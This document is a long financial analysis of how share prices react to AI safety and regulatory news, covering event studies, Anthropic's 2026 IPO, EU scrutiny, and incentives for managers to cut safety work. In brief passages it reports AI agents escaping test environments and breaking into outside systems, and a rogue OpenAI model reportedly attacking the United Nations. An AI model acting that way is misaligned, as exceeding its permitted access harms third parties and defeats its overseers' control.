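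Kris Shen's study, motivated partly by the EU Act, tests the market's reaction to President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Over the next ten trading days, the fifth of companies most exposed to AI underperformed the least exposed fifth by 1.84 percentage points, about 2.5 times the standard error. The gap narrowed when Shen excluded large companies. After the launch of ChatGPT, highly exposed companies did better by 1.49 points, and that gap narrowed when Shen excluded small companies.

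The window for the executive order is poor because it leaves out the day of the announcement, when investors should have reacted most, and includes two weeks of other news, during which the S&P 500 rose by nearly 6%. If the estimated difference in β between the two groups was too high by 0.3, that alone would produce a false loss of about 1.8 percentage points for the exposed companies. Most of these companies also weren't developing models powerful enough for the reporting requirement to matter.

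If the result is right, it conflicts with the simple view that regulation favors large companies, but not necessarily with the IMF paper. Which companies gain depends on who has to comply and how much of the cost rises with size. A rule that covers only the biggest developers raises their costs relative to smaller competitors, while a rule with high fixed costs for everyone puts the smaller companies at a disadvantage.

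Kris Shen also found that large companies with high AI exposure earned 0.67% to 0.99% a month more than standard models predicted between 2009 and 2024, and interprets this premium as compensation for the risk of regulation. Investors who fear a rule pay less for a share today, so they earn more on average while they hold it. But the high returns may also have come from AI turning out to be more profitable than investors expected. Option prices, which reflect investors' expectations, support a smaller premium, while another method gave mostly insignificant results.

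*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Yanhui Shen, 2026) tests whether investors demand extra returns for several types of AI risk. Shen classified 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 2016 and 2025 and measured how each company's shares moved with unexpected news of each type. There was enough news to test privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only misinformation had a reliable effect. Shares that rose most with such news earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than shares that rose least, after allowing for standard risk factors.

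Oddly, shares that rise on news about misinformation earn good returns. Yanhui Shen found that the largest peaks in this news came mostly from coverage of AI policy, including the EU AI Act, American executive orders and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. One interpretation is that this coverage makes future policy clearer, so the shares that rise on it belong to companies that benefit from clarity. Those companies would do badly when policy is uncertain, so investors would want a higher return for holding them.

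Less uncertainty can raise a share price even when the rule itself is costly. Suppose a company pays shareholders $10 a year per share, and investors see an even chance of a permanent rule that would reduce this to $9. They demand a return of 8.5% because of the uncertainty, so the share is worth $9.50/0.085, or $111.76. If the rule passes and the required return drops to 8%, the share is worth $9/0.08, or $112.50. The price has risen by 0.7% even though the rule cuts the payment by a tenth, so a rise doesn't show that a rule costs the company nothing.

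That example depends on investors treating uncertainty about AI policy as a risk they can't avoid by holding many different shares, and Yanhui Shen's evidence for this is indirect. The same pattern appeared before ChatGPT, when the newspaper published far fewer articles about AI risk. Companies whose shares rise with this news also tend to invest more, so the category may reflect some broader influence on such companies. The results don't show whether investors demand a higher return for the risk that an advanced AI system fails or causes a disaster, because there was no usable news measure for that category.

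## Applying the method to listed AI labs

In the autumn of 2026, news about AI safety coincided several times with large moves in technology shares. The heads of leading labs called for slower development in September, Anthropic went public in November with a long list of warnings in its prospectus, and in December the EU was preparing to investigate the company. An event study can be run on each of these, but each is a single case, and the results are much too noisy to predict how investors would react next time.

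### The call for a slowdown in September

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to ifeng's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its most capable models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed with him before markets opened on Monday.

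Weekend news is easy to date, because nobody could trade on it until Monday, September 14. But Coxon and Hubinger had posted their warnings the previous week, so Friday's prices may already have reflected some of the news about danger.

The table shows what happened on Monday. Most of the figures come from the Associated Press's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). Those for the Chinese labs come from Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), and those for the cybersecurity companies from the Austrian news agency APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). The figures for the four big buyers of computing power come from *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), which *Fortune* published before noon, so they are not closing prices.

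| Shares | Change | Measured | Other news about the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Close | |
| Arm | −9.3% | Close | |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | Morning | |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning | |
| Meta | About +1.4% | Morning | |
| Amazon | About −1.6% | Morning | |
| SpaceX | −2% | Close | |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Close, Tokyo | OpenAI put off its listing |
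| Zhipu | −9.1% | Close, Hong Kong | Raising $5 billion |
| MiniMax | −6.5% | Close, Hong Kong | |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta | +12% to +14% | Close | |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | Close | |

Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains. The S&P 500's communication services sector, which they dominate, closed up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The technology sector, which includes Nvidia and Microsoft, fell 1.67%, so Microsoft's closing move is harder to guess.

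Nvidia's abnormal return, after subtracting the S&P 500's return, is −2.9%. If its daily noise is 2%, that is not statistically significant. SpaceX's −1.5% is not significant either. The gains in cybersecurity stocks are far larger than ordinary noise, and so is Arm's fall unless its shares are unusually volatile.

The S&P 500 is an imperfect benchmark here because Nvidia is a large part of it. If Nvidia makes up 8% of the index, its own fall accounts for more than half of the index's decline, so subtracting that decline slightly understates the effect. More shares in the index rose than fell. An index that gives every company equal weight would have been a better choice.

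News reports also attributed Monday's losses to oil prices and interest rates, but neither explains why Arm fell 9% on a day when Palo Alto Networks rose 13%. Oil closed 1% higher. The yield on ten-year government bonds briefly reached 5% and closed at 4.98%, compared with 4.96% on Friday. If the rate at which investors discount a company's profits had risen by the same amount, from 8% to 8.02%, a constant stream of profits would have lost 0.25% of its value.

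### What investors may have been reacting to

Investors could have drawn at least three conclusions from the weekend's news: that labs might buy fewer chips, that labs might become more profitable because they could all spend less on competing with one another, and that AI might be more dangerous than investors had thought. The next table shows how each conclusion should have affected share prices.

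| Shares | Labs buy fewer chips | Labs save money by slowing together | AI is more dangerous | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmakers | Down | Down | Unclear | Down |
| Alphabet, Meta | Up | Up | Down | Up |
| Chinese labs | Little change | Up | Down | Down |
| Cybersecurity companies | Little change | Little change | Up | Up |

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, favored the explanation based on chips. He told *Fortune* that if progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop adding data centers and collect the returns on what they had already built. Amazon did something similar with its warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow surged. But Amazon's shares fell that Monday morning, which doesn't fit Luria's explanation.

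Other analysts thought investors were worrying too much. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a significant new risk for chip companies but did not expect a massive slowdown, because the leading labs had recently committed to large new infrastructure projects. The research firm Bernstein pointed out that slowing down is not the same as pausing, and that most demand for AI chips now comes from running models, not training them. These views are consistent with the fall in Nvidia's shares, since a 10% chance of a slowdown that cuts the company's value by 30% would lower the price by 3%.

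Savings from a joint slowdown are a less plausible explanation for the rise in Alphabet's shares. In the earlier example of two labs in a spending race, a rule that limited both of them raised each lab's profit by 40%. If a lab like that made up a tenth of Alphabet's value, a slowdown that was sure to happen would raise the share price by 4%, so a 2% rise would mean that investors thought a slowdown was 50% likely. They had little reason to be so confident. Luria noted that no lab had announced a halt to training, and President Trump wrote on Monday that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A 2% rise is also within the normal fluctuations of a stock like Alphabet's.

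Zhipu and MiniMax, the Chinese labs, both fell, although they should have gained if investors expected their American competitors to slow down. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, argued that day that other model developers could use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing down. Zhipu's fall may reflect its announced plan to raise $5 billion, since new shares dilute existing ones. MiniMax's fall is better evidence of how investors reacted because it made no such announcement. Its investors may have feared that regulators everywhere would become stricter, or they may simply have been selling AI stocks in general.

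Hong Kong closed several hours before New York opened, which complicates this comparison. When Caixin published its report, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were down about 1% in early trading, but by mid-morning Alphabet and Microsoft had risen. The Asian closing prices therefore reflect investors' first impression, which American investors partly revised the same day. A researcher should add Tuesday's returns for the Asian companies before comparing them with the American ones.

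The gains in cybersecurity shares are the best evidence that the news made AI seem more dangerous. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Companies that believe him will buy more cybersecurity protection.

Some of those gains may have had nothing to do with hacking. Shares in other software companies also rose, including Intuit (5.5%), Autodesk (7.8%) and Adobe (5.3%). Investors had sold these shares for fear that AI would take the companies' customers, and slower AI progress would give the companies more time to adapt. Cybersecurity companies gained about 13%, and subtracting the 6.2% average gain of these three companies leaves about seven percentage points that could reflect fear of attacks.

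Even the seven points may be too high, because reporters tend to mention the shares that moved most. For example, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge Monday as chip names take a beating* (2026) lists the day's biggest winners and losers. The security company Zscaler led the winners with a gain of 16.8%, and Coherent, which makes optical components, led the losers with a loss of 12.5%. A proper study would choose the companies in each group before looking at their returns.

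The day's price moves can't show whether investors punish a lab for being careful. Over a single weekend, investors learned about a hazard, a lab's voluntary safety measures, and a possible limit on the whole industry. Neither Anthropic, which had made the proposal, nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time. SoftBank was the closest substitute for OpenAI, but its shares had a separate reason to fall, because a later OpenAI listing would mean a longer wait before SoftBank could easily sell its stake.

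### The following weeks

Before trading began, market watchers had told Bloomberg that any weakness in chip shares might be brief (*Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact*, 2026). The S&P 500 fell another 0.5% on Tuesday, when investors were mainly worried about higher interest rates. CrowdStrike was up a further 3% that afternoon (Moadel, *CrowdStrike Advances 3%*, 2026), so Monday's jump did not immediately reverse.

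A week after the fall, on September 21, the Nasdaq Composite gained 599 points and reached a record. Venema (2026) reported in *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High* that Intel, AMD and Arm surged because of optimism about a new AI agent from Meta. Because the recovery coincided with this good news, it doesn't show that investors had forgotten about the slowdown. Chip shares might have risen even further if nobody had called for restraint. The rebound after car recalls is difficult to interpret for the same reason.

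On September 28, stocks fell amid reports that a rogue OpenAI model had attacked the United Nations. The news revealed a hazard and involved no precaution, so in principle it could be compared with the events of September 14. But *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) also attributed the fall to the war between the United States and Iran, and OpenAI still had no share price.

Chip shares also fall sharply without any news about safety. On October 22 the PHLX Semiconductor Index lost 6.7% because investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026). The same index was down almost 6% on the morning of September 14. If falls of that size happen every month or two for other reasons, the reaction to Amodei's essay is less remarkable than it seemed at the time.

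### Anthropic's warnings and its offer price

Anthropic's prospectus, published on October 26, contained 93 pages of risk factors. *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* (Lim, 2026) reports that analysts described this as unprecedented for a new listing. Anthropic wrote that the chance of a catastrophe would rise as AI systems took over more of AI research than people could evaluate. It also warned that its models could help people develop biological and chemical weapons, spy on citizens or carry out large cyberattacks.

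The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both rose that day, but investors were reacting to more than the warnings. They were also learning about Anthropic's finances and the size of the sale, and several large technology companies were about to report earnings. Much of the danger was already public, since Amodei had described it in September.

Analysts disagreed about how the warnings would affect the share price. Lim reported that investors might at first demand a higher return from AI companies because of the risks of misuse and regulation. James Ooi of the brokerage Tiger Brokers thought the disclosures would help in the long run, because they are a sign that managers understand the risks. A company also protects itself by listing every danger it can think of, because shareholders who lose money find it harder to sue over a risk it disclosed.

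On November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, 6% above the top of its $70 to $78 target range (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). The people who set the range knew about the warnings in the risk factors, so the range should already have included any discount for them. The extra $5 shows only that demand for the shares was stronger than expected. Measuring the discount would require knowing what investors would have paid for the same company with shorter risk factors, which nobody observed.

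A comparison over a longer period does rule out the most extreme version of the claim that investors punish caution. In May, private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The offer price implied a value of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), including roughly $105 billion of new money the company was about to receive. Without that money, the value rose by about 45% in six months, during which Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Investors may still have marked the company down for his request, but if so, growth in its business more than made up for the loss.

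### The first two days of trading

Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned because demand was high. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering covered 1.127 billion shares and raised $93.5 billion, including $1.96 billion for existing shareholders who sold some of theirs. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion.

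The table combines the first-day prices reported by CBS News with the percentage changes in Dina (2026), *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*.

| Time | Price | Compared with the offer price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer, November 18 | $83.00 | |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | +34% |
| Highest price that day | About $115 | +39% |
| Mid-afternoon | About $95 | +14% |
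| Close | About $97 | +17% |
| November 20, before the market opened | Below $87.50 | Up to +5% |

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that the closing price valued the company at $1.75 trillion. That morning, at the ceremony to open trading on the Nasdaq, Amodei had promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and under human control. A defender of precaution could point out that the shares then gained 17%.

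That would be a mistake, because the 17% is the difference between the price Anthropic negotiated with its banks and the first closing price on the exchange. Banks often set the offer price below what investors will pay so that the sale succeeds. Amodei also spoke before the shares began trading, so there was no earlier market price to compare with, and he had been making similar promises for months.

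The next morning's fall is no better evidence that investors dislike caution, because none of the possible causes was news about safety at Anthropic. Before the market opened on November 20, the shares were down more than 10%. Dina cites a global sell-off, worry about Nvidia after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which could make new data centers harder to approve. Apple was also reportedly planning its own AI agent.

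How much of the fall was specific to Anthropic depends on its β, which nobody knew. Futures on the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, were down 1.8%. A fall of 10% therefore leaves an abnormal return of −8.2% if Anthropic's β is 1, −6.4% if it is 2, and −4.6% if it is 3. Pre-market prices also come from relatively few trades, so they are less reliable than closing prices.

The small supply of shares adds to the noise, because a modest number of buyers or sellers can change the price of every share. At $83 a share, a value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so the public offering covered only about 6% of the company. Anthropic's price will also be affected when its other shareholders become free to sell, as Zhipu's and MiniMax's were in July.

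### The EU investigation in December

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's shares rose by about 1% that day, while the wider market fell.

The investigation wasn't new. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had announced on October 14 that its AI Office was demanding information from developers. Press reports named Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office had already judged that the documents the two companies sent voluntarily were insufficient. All of this happened more than a month before Anthropic listed, so investors who paid $83 could have taken it into account.

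The potential fine is also tiny compared with Anthropic's value. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so the largest fine would be about $2.0 billion, or 0.12% of the company's value at the end of its first day of trading. A routine 1% change in the share price changes that value by $17.5 billion, more than eight times the fine.

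The expected cost of the news was smaller still. Suppose investors had already thought a formal investigation 60% likely, and expected one in three such investigations to end with the maximum fine. The report would then have lowered the company's value by

0.4 × (1/3) × $2.0 billion = $0.27 billion

which is about a cent and a half per share. Some lawyers think that even this is too pessimistic, Constantin reports, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing.

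Besides imposing fines, the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. If the EU accounts for 15% of Anthropic's value, every one-percentage-point increase in the chance of permanently losing that market costs shareholders $2.6 billion, more than the largest fine. An investigation might also lead to stricter rules elsewhere or make business customers nervous. An analyst estimating what the news cost Anthropic should therefore pay more attention to signs of restrictions on its models than to the fine.

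Investors may have expected restrictions even though Anthropic's shares rose 1% that day. If the shares have daily noise of 4%, an abnormal return must be nearly 8%, a gain or loss of about $140 billion, to be statistically significant. The investigation could have cost shareholders $50 billion, twenty-five times the maximum fine, and a study of that day's return would probably have missed it.

### Why ten days of prices are not enough

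By the evening of December 3, Anthropic's shares had ten closing prices, which give nine daily returns, not counting the jump from the offer price to the first close. Estimates of α and β from a market model fitted to those nine returns wouldn't mean much.

The standard error of β is

σ / √Σ(Mₜ − M̄)²

If noise (σ) is 4% a day and the market's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.2%, estimating β from nine daily returns gives a standard error of 1.2. An estimated β of 1.5 would then have a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 4.3. With 250 returns, the interval would run from 1.1 to 1.9.

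The estimate of the noise is almost as imprecise. If the noise estimated from the nine returns is 4%, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.6% to 8.1%. With both problems taken into account, Anthropic's abnormal return on a day when the market falls 1.5% would have to be nearly 11%, or about $190 billion, to be statistically significant. These calculations also assume that the first two weeks of trading were typical, but those weeks included a worldwide sell-off.

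The simplest substitute is to subtract the market's return from Anthropic's, which MacKinlay recommends only when necessary. This assumes a β of 1, but fast-growing technology companies usually react more strongly than average to the market, so a careful analyst would repeat the calculation with several values of β. If the market fell 1% on December 4, for example, Anthropic's abnormal return was about 2% with a β of 1 and 4% with a β of 3. Both results are positive but not statistically significant, so the choice of β doesn't change the conclusion.

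An analyst can also use a β estimated from similar companies. For news that concerns only Anthropic, the analyst can use a portfolio of chip and cloud computing companies as the benchmark to remove much of the ordinary movement in AI shares. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are awkward choices because they own Anthropic shares, although their stakes are too small to matter much.

Shorter windows help more than a better β. A trading day in New York has 390 minutes. If the noise is spread evenly over the day, a 30-minute window has noise of

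4% × √(30/390) = 1.1%

and a reaction of 2.2% is enough to be statistically significant. The market also moves less in half an hour, so an error in β does less harm. The analyst needs to know to the minute when the news came out, and must assume that investors understood it quickly, which is more plausible for a fine than for a technical report on a model's behavior.

Once options on the shares trade actively, analysts can estimate the noise from option prices without a share price history, because options cost more when investors expect larger moves. Since these estimates reflect expectations, they also include the effect of any large event that investors are waiting for.

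### What a delayed release should cost

None of these events matches the one that worries Tallarita, in which a lab holds back a finished model for extra tests. The loss in his example can still be estimated. Suppose a two-month delay pushes all of Anthropic's future profits back by two months, and investors discount them at 8% a year. The company's value then falls by 1.3%, or about $22 billion. The loss should be much smaller if the delay affects only one model and its customers wait, but it could be much larger if they move to a competitor and never return.

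With daily noise of 4%, a researcher would need nearly 80 delays of this kind to detect a 1.3% loss reliably. With 30-minute windows, about six would be enough, but each would have to be announced during trading hours, on a day without an earnings report or a worrying test result. A lab that wanted to measure the cost of its caution could announce the delay and the test results separately, though investors would have to guess at the missing information until the second announcement.

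## Tracing how a share price reaches decisions inside a lab

A two-month delay that cost Anthropic's shareholders $22 billion would be harder to ignore if the people deciding on it owned shares or needed shareholders' money or votes. Anthropic's founders and employees own many shares, and the company faces enormous computing bills. But public shareholders have almost no power to outvote the founders, so the pressure is more likely to come from insiders' own wealth than from angry investors.

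### What founders and employees own

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares. At the November 20 closing price of $88.30, each founder's stake is worth $21.2 billion. If a delay lowered the price by 1.3%, each founder would lose about $275 million on paper.

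The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so only $55 million of that loss would fall on shares they mean to keep. Huamani points out that the pledge is voluntary. The founders may also still care about the price, because a lower price means less money for the causes they support. Anthropic has put another 846.8 million shares, worth about $75 billion, into its own public benefit fund. A founder who expects this money to save lives may worry more about the share price than one who would spend it on themselves.

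Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, NPR reported, or about $44 million each. A 1.3% fall would reduce the average holding by $570,000. Most employees probably own much less than that average, because those who joined early received shares when the company was worth far less. The $232 billion estimate may also include people who have left, since it matches the value, at $74 a share, of everything held by current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders.

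That group could sell up to 10% of its holdings on the first day of trading. Other restricted shares become available for sale 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date, subject to conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The table gives the dates and amounts from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

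| Date | Shares that holders become free to sell |
| --- | --- |
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

These dates matter because the sooner people plan to sell, the more they care about the current share price rather than what the company is really worth. Suppose a delay would cost shareholders 3% at once but prevent failures that would otherwise cost them 5% on average next year. An employee who sells a fraction s of their shares before any failures loses 3% with the delay and 5% × (1 − s) without it, so the delay is better for them as long as s is below 40%. A 10% cap on early sales therefore keeps employees' interests close to those of long-term shareholders, whereas an employee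 who could sell half their shares early would do better without the delay.

The law also limits this temptation, since employees may not trade on important information that the company has not made public. Selling some shares can also make people more independent. An employee who has sold $4 million of shares can afford to resign over a safety decision, and can argue against a release without worrying about the next bonus.

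### Raising money for computing

A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and sells $100 billion of new shares, the buyers get 6.25% of the company. If its value has fallen by 10%, they get 6.9%. If the fall is an overreaction, the extra 0.65 percentage points transfer about $10 billion of value from existing shareholders to the new ones. If the fall is justified, the new buyers pay a fair price, and the sale doesn't add to existing shareholders' losses.

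Anthropic is unlikely to need such a sale soon. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's registration statement, put its cash at $131 billion in October. The listing and the private sale brought the company about $117 billion more. But Mowshowitz estimated its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion for future computing and infrastructure leases alone. The company will have to pay most of this from future revenue, loans or new shares.

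A lab with a year or two of cash can wait for its share price to recover before it sells more shares. One with three months of cash would have to accept whatever investors offered, and its managers would hesitate to announce anything investors might dislike. Carmakers with debt about to mature similarly put off large recalls until they had refinanced.

Noise in the share price could also raise a company's cost of capital. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* describes how trades unrelated to a company's prospects make its shares more volatile, which may lead investors to demand a higher return. A project that earns 8.2% a year is worth doing if capital costs 8%, but not if it costs 8.5%. This applies both to a data center and to a safety team whose work prevents expensive accidents.

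### Votes and lawsuits

Shareholders who dislike a company's caution would normally threaten to replace its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows why this would be difficult. A single Class F share, held by a company that the founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, which leaves public shareholders with at most 49.9%. Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's, so outside investors could then matter.

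The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not like one set up for AI safety.

Investors could respond to weak voting rights by paying less for the shares. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares since 1980. In the three years after listing, their shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points. Investors may have paid too little at first, but these companies may also have been stronger to begin with, because founders of the most promising companies are in the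 best position to insist on keeping control.

A lawsuit against Anthropic for being too careful would be hard to win because the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. They could defend a two-month delay on any of those grounds, including the financial one if the delay prevented a costly accident.

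Shareholders have a better case if the company hides a danger. Suppose a lab conceals a failed safety test, and its shares fall by $7 when the truth comes out. If investors bought 1.127 billion shares at the inflated price, as many as Anthropic sold in its offering, they lose $7.9 billion. That is about four times the largest fine the EU AI Act would allow at Anthropic's current revenue. Companies usually settle such cases for a small part of the calculated loss, so the real deterrent is weaker, but it still gives labs a reason to disclose dangers.

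### Treating the price as information

Managers may also pay attention to the share price because they think investors know something they don't. Investors may know more about whether customers would wait for a delayed model, though they can't judge a lab's test results better than its own researchers. If the share price falls after the lab announces a delay, managers could reasonably expect more customers to leave.

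They should usually change their minds very little. Suppose managers expect a delay to have no effect on the company's value, with a standard deviation of one percentage point around that guess. If the shares have daily noise of 4% and fall by 5% relative to the market, the best estimate of the delay's effect is

−5% × 1² / (1² + 4²) = −0.3%

The other 4.7 points are most likely noise. A manager who took the whole 5% as the cost of caution would exaggerate that cost seventeenfold. Reading too much into single days can also lead to the opposite mistake. Marcus and Bromiley worried that managers who had seen a few recalls would conclude that investors don't care.

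### Why managers cut safety work even when investors aren't fooled

Short-term shareholders don't necessarily make a company short-sighted. If investors can see that a safety program will raise profits in five years, the share price rises as soon as they hear about it, so even someone who sells the next day gains. Short-term shareholders become a problem when investors can't see the program, because the share price then doesn't reflect its benefits.

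*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) models this for any investment that outsiders can't separate from ordinary running costs. Safety testing is a good example, since its cost shows up as salaries and computing time. In the version below, managers can raise this year's profit by cutting safety work, but the cuts lower next year's profit through failures and lost customers.

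Without any cuts, profit in year t would be

nₜ = zₜ + vₜ

where zₜ is the lasting part, which drifts unpredictably from year to year, and vₜ is temporary good or bad luck. If managers cut bₜ from safety work, the profit that investors see is

eₜ = nₜ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁)

where c(bₜ₋₁) is this year's cost of last year's cuts. Managers cut the least useful work first, so each further dollar of cuts does more damage. The first dollar costs 1 + r a year later, where r is the discount rate. Cutting nothing is therefore best for the company in the long run.

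Investors see the profit but not the cuts, and they use the profit to forecast future years. If this year's profit is $1 higher than they expected, they raise their forecast for every later year by w dollars, which raises the company's value by w/r. The weight w depends on how much of the variation in profit is lasting:

w = √(k + k²/4) − k/2

Here k is the variance of the yearly changes in z divided by the variance of v. If k is 0.5, w is also 0.5. With a discount rate of 8%, an unexpected dollar of profit then adds $6.25 to the company's value.

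Now suppose the managers will sell a fraction s of their shares at this year's price and keep the rest. An extra dollar of cuts gives them $1 in profit now and s × w/r from selling at a higher price. It costs them (1 − s) × c′(b)/(1 + r) on the shares they keep, where c′(b) is the damage done next year by the last dollar cut. They stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives Stein's condition:

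c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − s)] × [1 + s × w/r]

If s is zero, the right side is 1 + r and the managers cut nothing. If r is 8%, w is 0.5 and s is 10%, the right side is 1.95, so the managers keep cutting until the last dollar they save costs the company $1.95 a year later.

To put this in dollars, suppose cutting b billion dollars costs 1.08b + 0.25b² billion the next year. The last column shows the present value of what the company loses from each year's cuts, after subtracting the money saved.

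| Shares sold at this year's price | Weight on current profit | Damage from the last dollar cut | Safety work cut | Loss to the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | $1.08 | None | None |
| 2% | 0.5 | $1.24 | $0.32 billion | $0.02 billion |
| 10% | 0.5 | $1.95 | $1.74 billion | $0.70 billion |
| 20% | 0.5 | $3.04 | $3.92 billion | $3.55 billion |
| 10% | 0.1 | $1.35 | $0.54 billion | $0.07 billion |

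Investors can work out that managers who sell 10% of their shares will cut $1.74 billion from safety work, and they adjust the reported profit accordingly, so the share price is correct on average. But if an honest manager restored the safety work, this year's profit would be $1.74 billion lower than investors expected. Because investors can't see the reason, they would assume that business had worsened and lower the company's value by $10.9 billion. Next year's profit would be $2.6 billion higher than otherwise, but by then the manager would have sold shares at the low price. Everyone would be better off if managers never cut safety work and investors never expected them to, but then any manager could profit by cutting a little.

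An event study can miss the problem. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, and the economist Michael Jensen took this as a sign that managers had no reason to invest too little. Stein replied that managers under pressure approve only the best projects, so investors are right to welcome the few they hear about. In the example, a safety measure has to return at least 95% to be approved, so a rise in a lab's shares after it announces new testing wouldn't show that the lab does enough testing.

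The numbers depend on s. Stein suggests that s rises with managers' own plans to sell, the threat of a takeover that would force them to sell at the market price, and the need to issue new shares. Anthropic's founders have little to fear from a takeover because they control the votes, and the company's cash makes issuing shares less urgent. Employees with shares to sell this winter remain the most obvious source of pressure.

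The weight w should be low for a young company, because this year's profit is weak evidence about its distant future. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups that they don't worry about current earnings "until they turn positive". But investors in AI labs watch revenue closely. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 45% above the previous quarter's, but growth had slowed. When the figure came out, prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in the company's value, according to Mowshowitz. For such a company, releasing a model sooner is a more tempting shortcut than saving on the safety team's salaries, because it adds revenue at once.

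This temptation could grow stronger early next year. Two trading days after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, holders will be free to sell 1.7 billion shares, by far the largest release on the published schedule. Any employee who plans to sell at that point has a reason to want good figures in that report.

### Injuries, emissions and recalls

Surveys suggest that managers behave somewhat as in Stein's model. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites surveys in which companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justified, and gave up profitable investments to meet earnings targets. In a survey that Stein cites, about 500 large American and Japanese companies ranked nine objectives. American executives ranked a higher share price second, while Japanese executives ranked it last.

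Workplace injuries offer more direct evidence on safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used OSHA injury records from individual American workplaces to compare companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured each year in the first group and one in 27 in the second from 2002 to 2011. For a company with 10,000 workers, the difference is about 46 injuries a year.

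If busy years were raising both profits and injuries without anyone cutting corners, companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should have had the most injuries, but they didn't. Caskey and Ozel also linked the higher injury rates to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and maintenance. One would expect this pattern if some managers were squeezing out the last few cents of profit per share. In *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* (2017), Ozel described an economic trade-off in which managers "might decide to risk injuries" for investors' sake. The study can't show that any particular manager made that choice knowingly.

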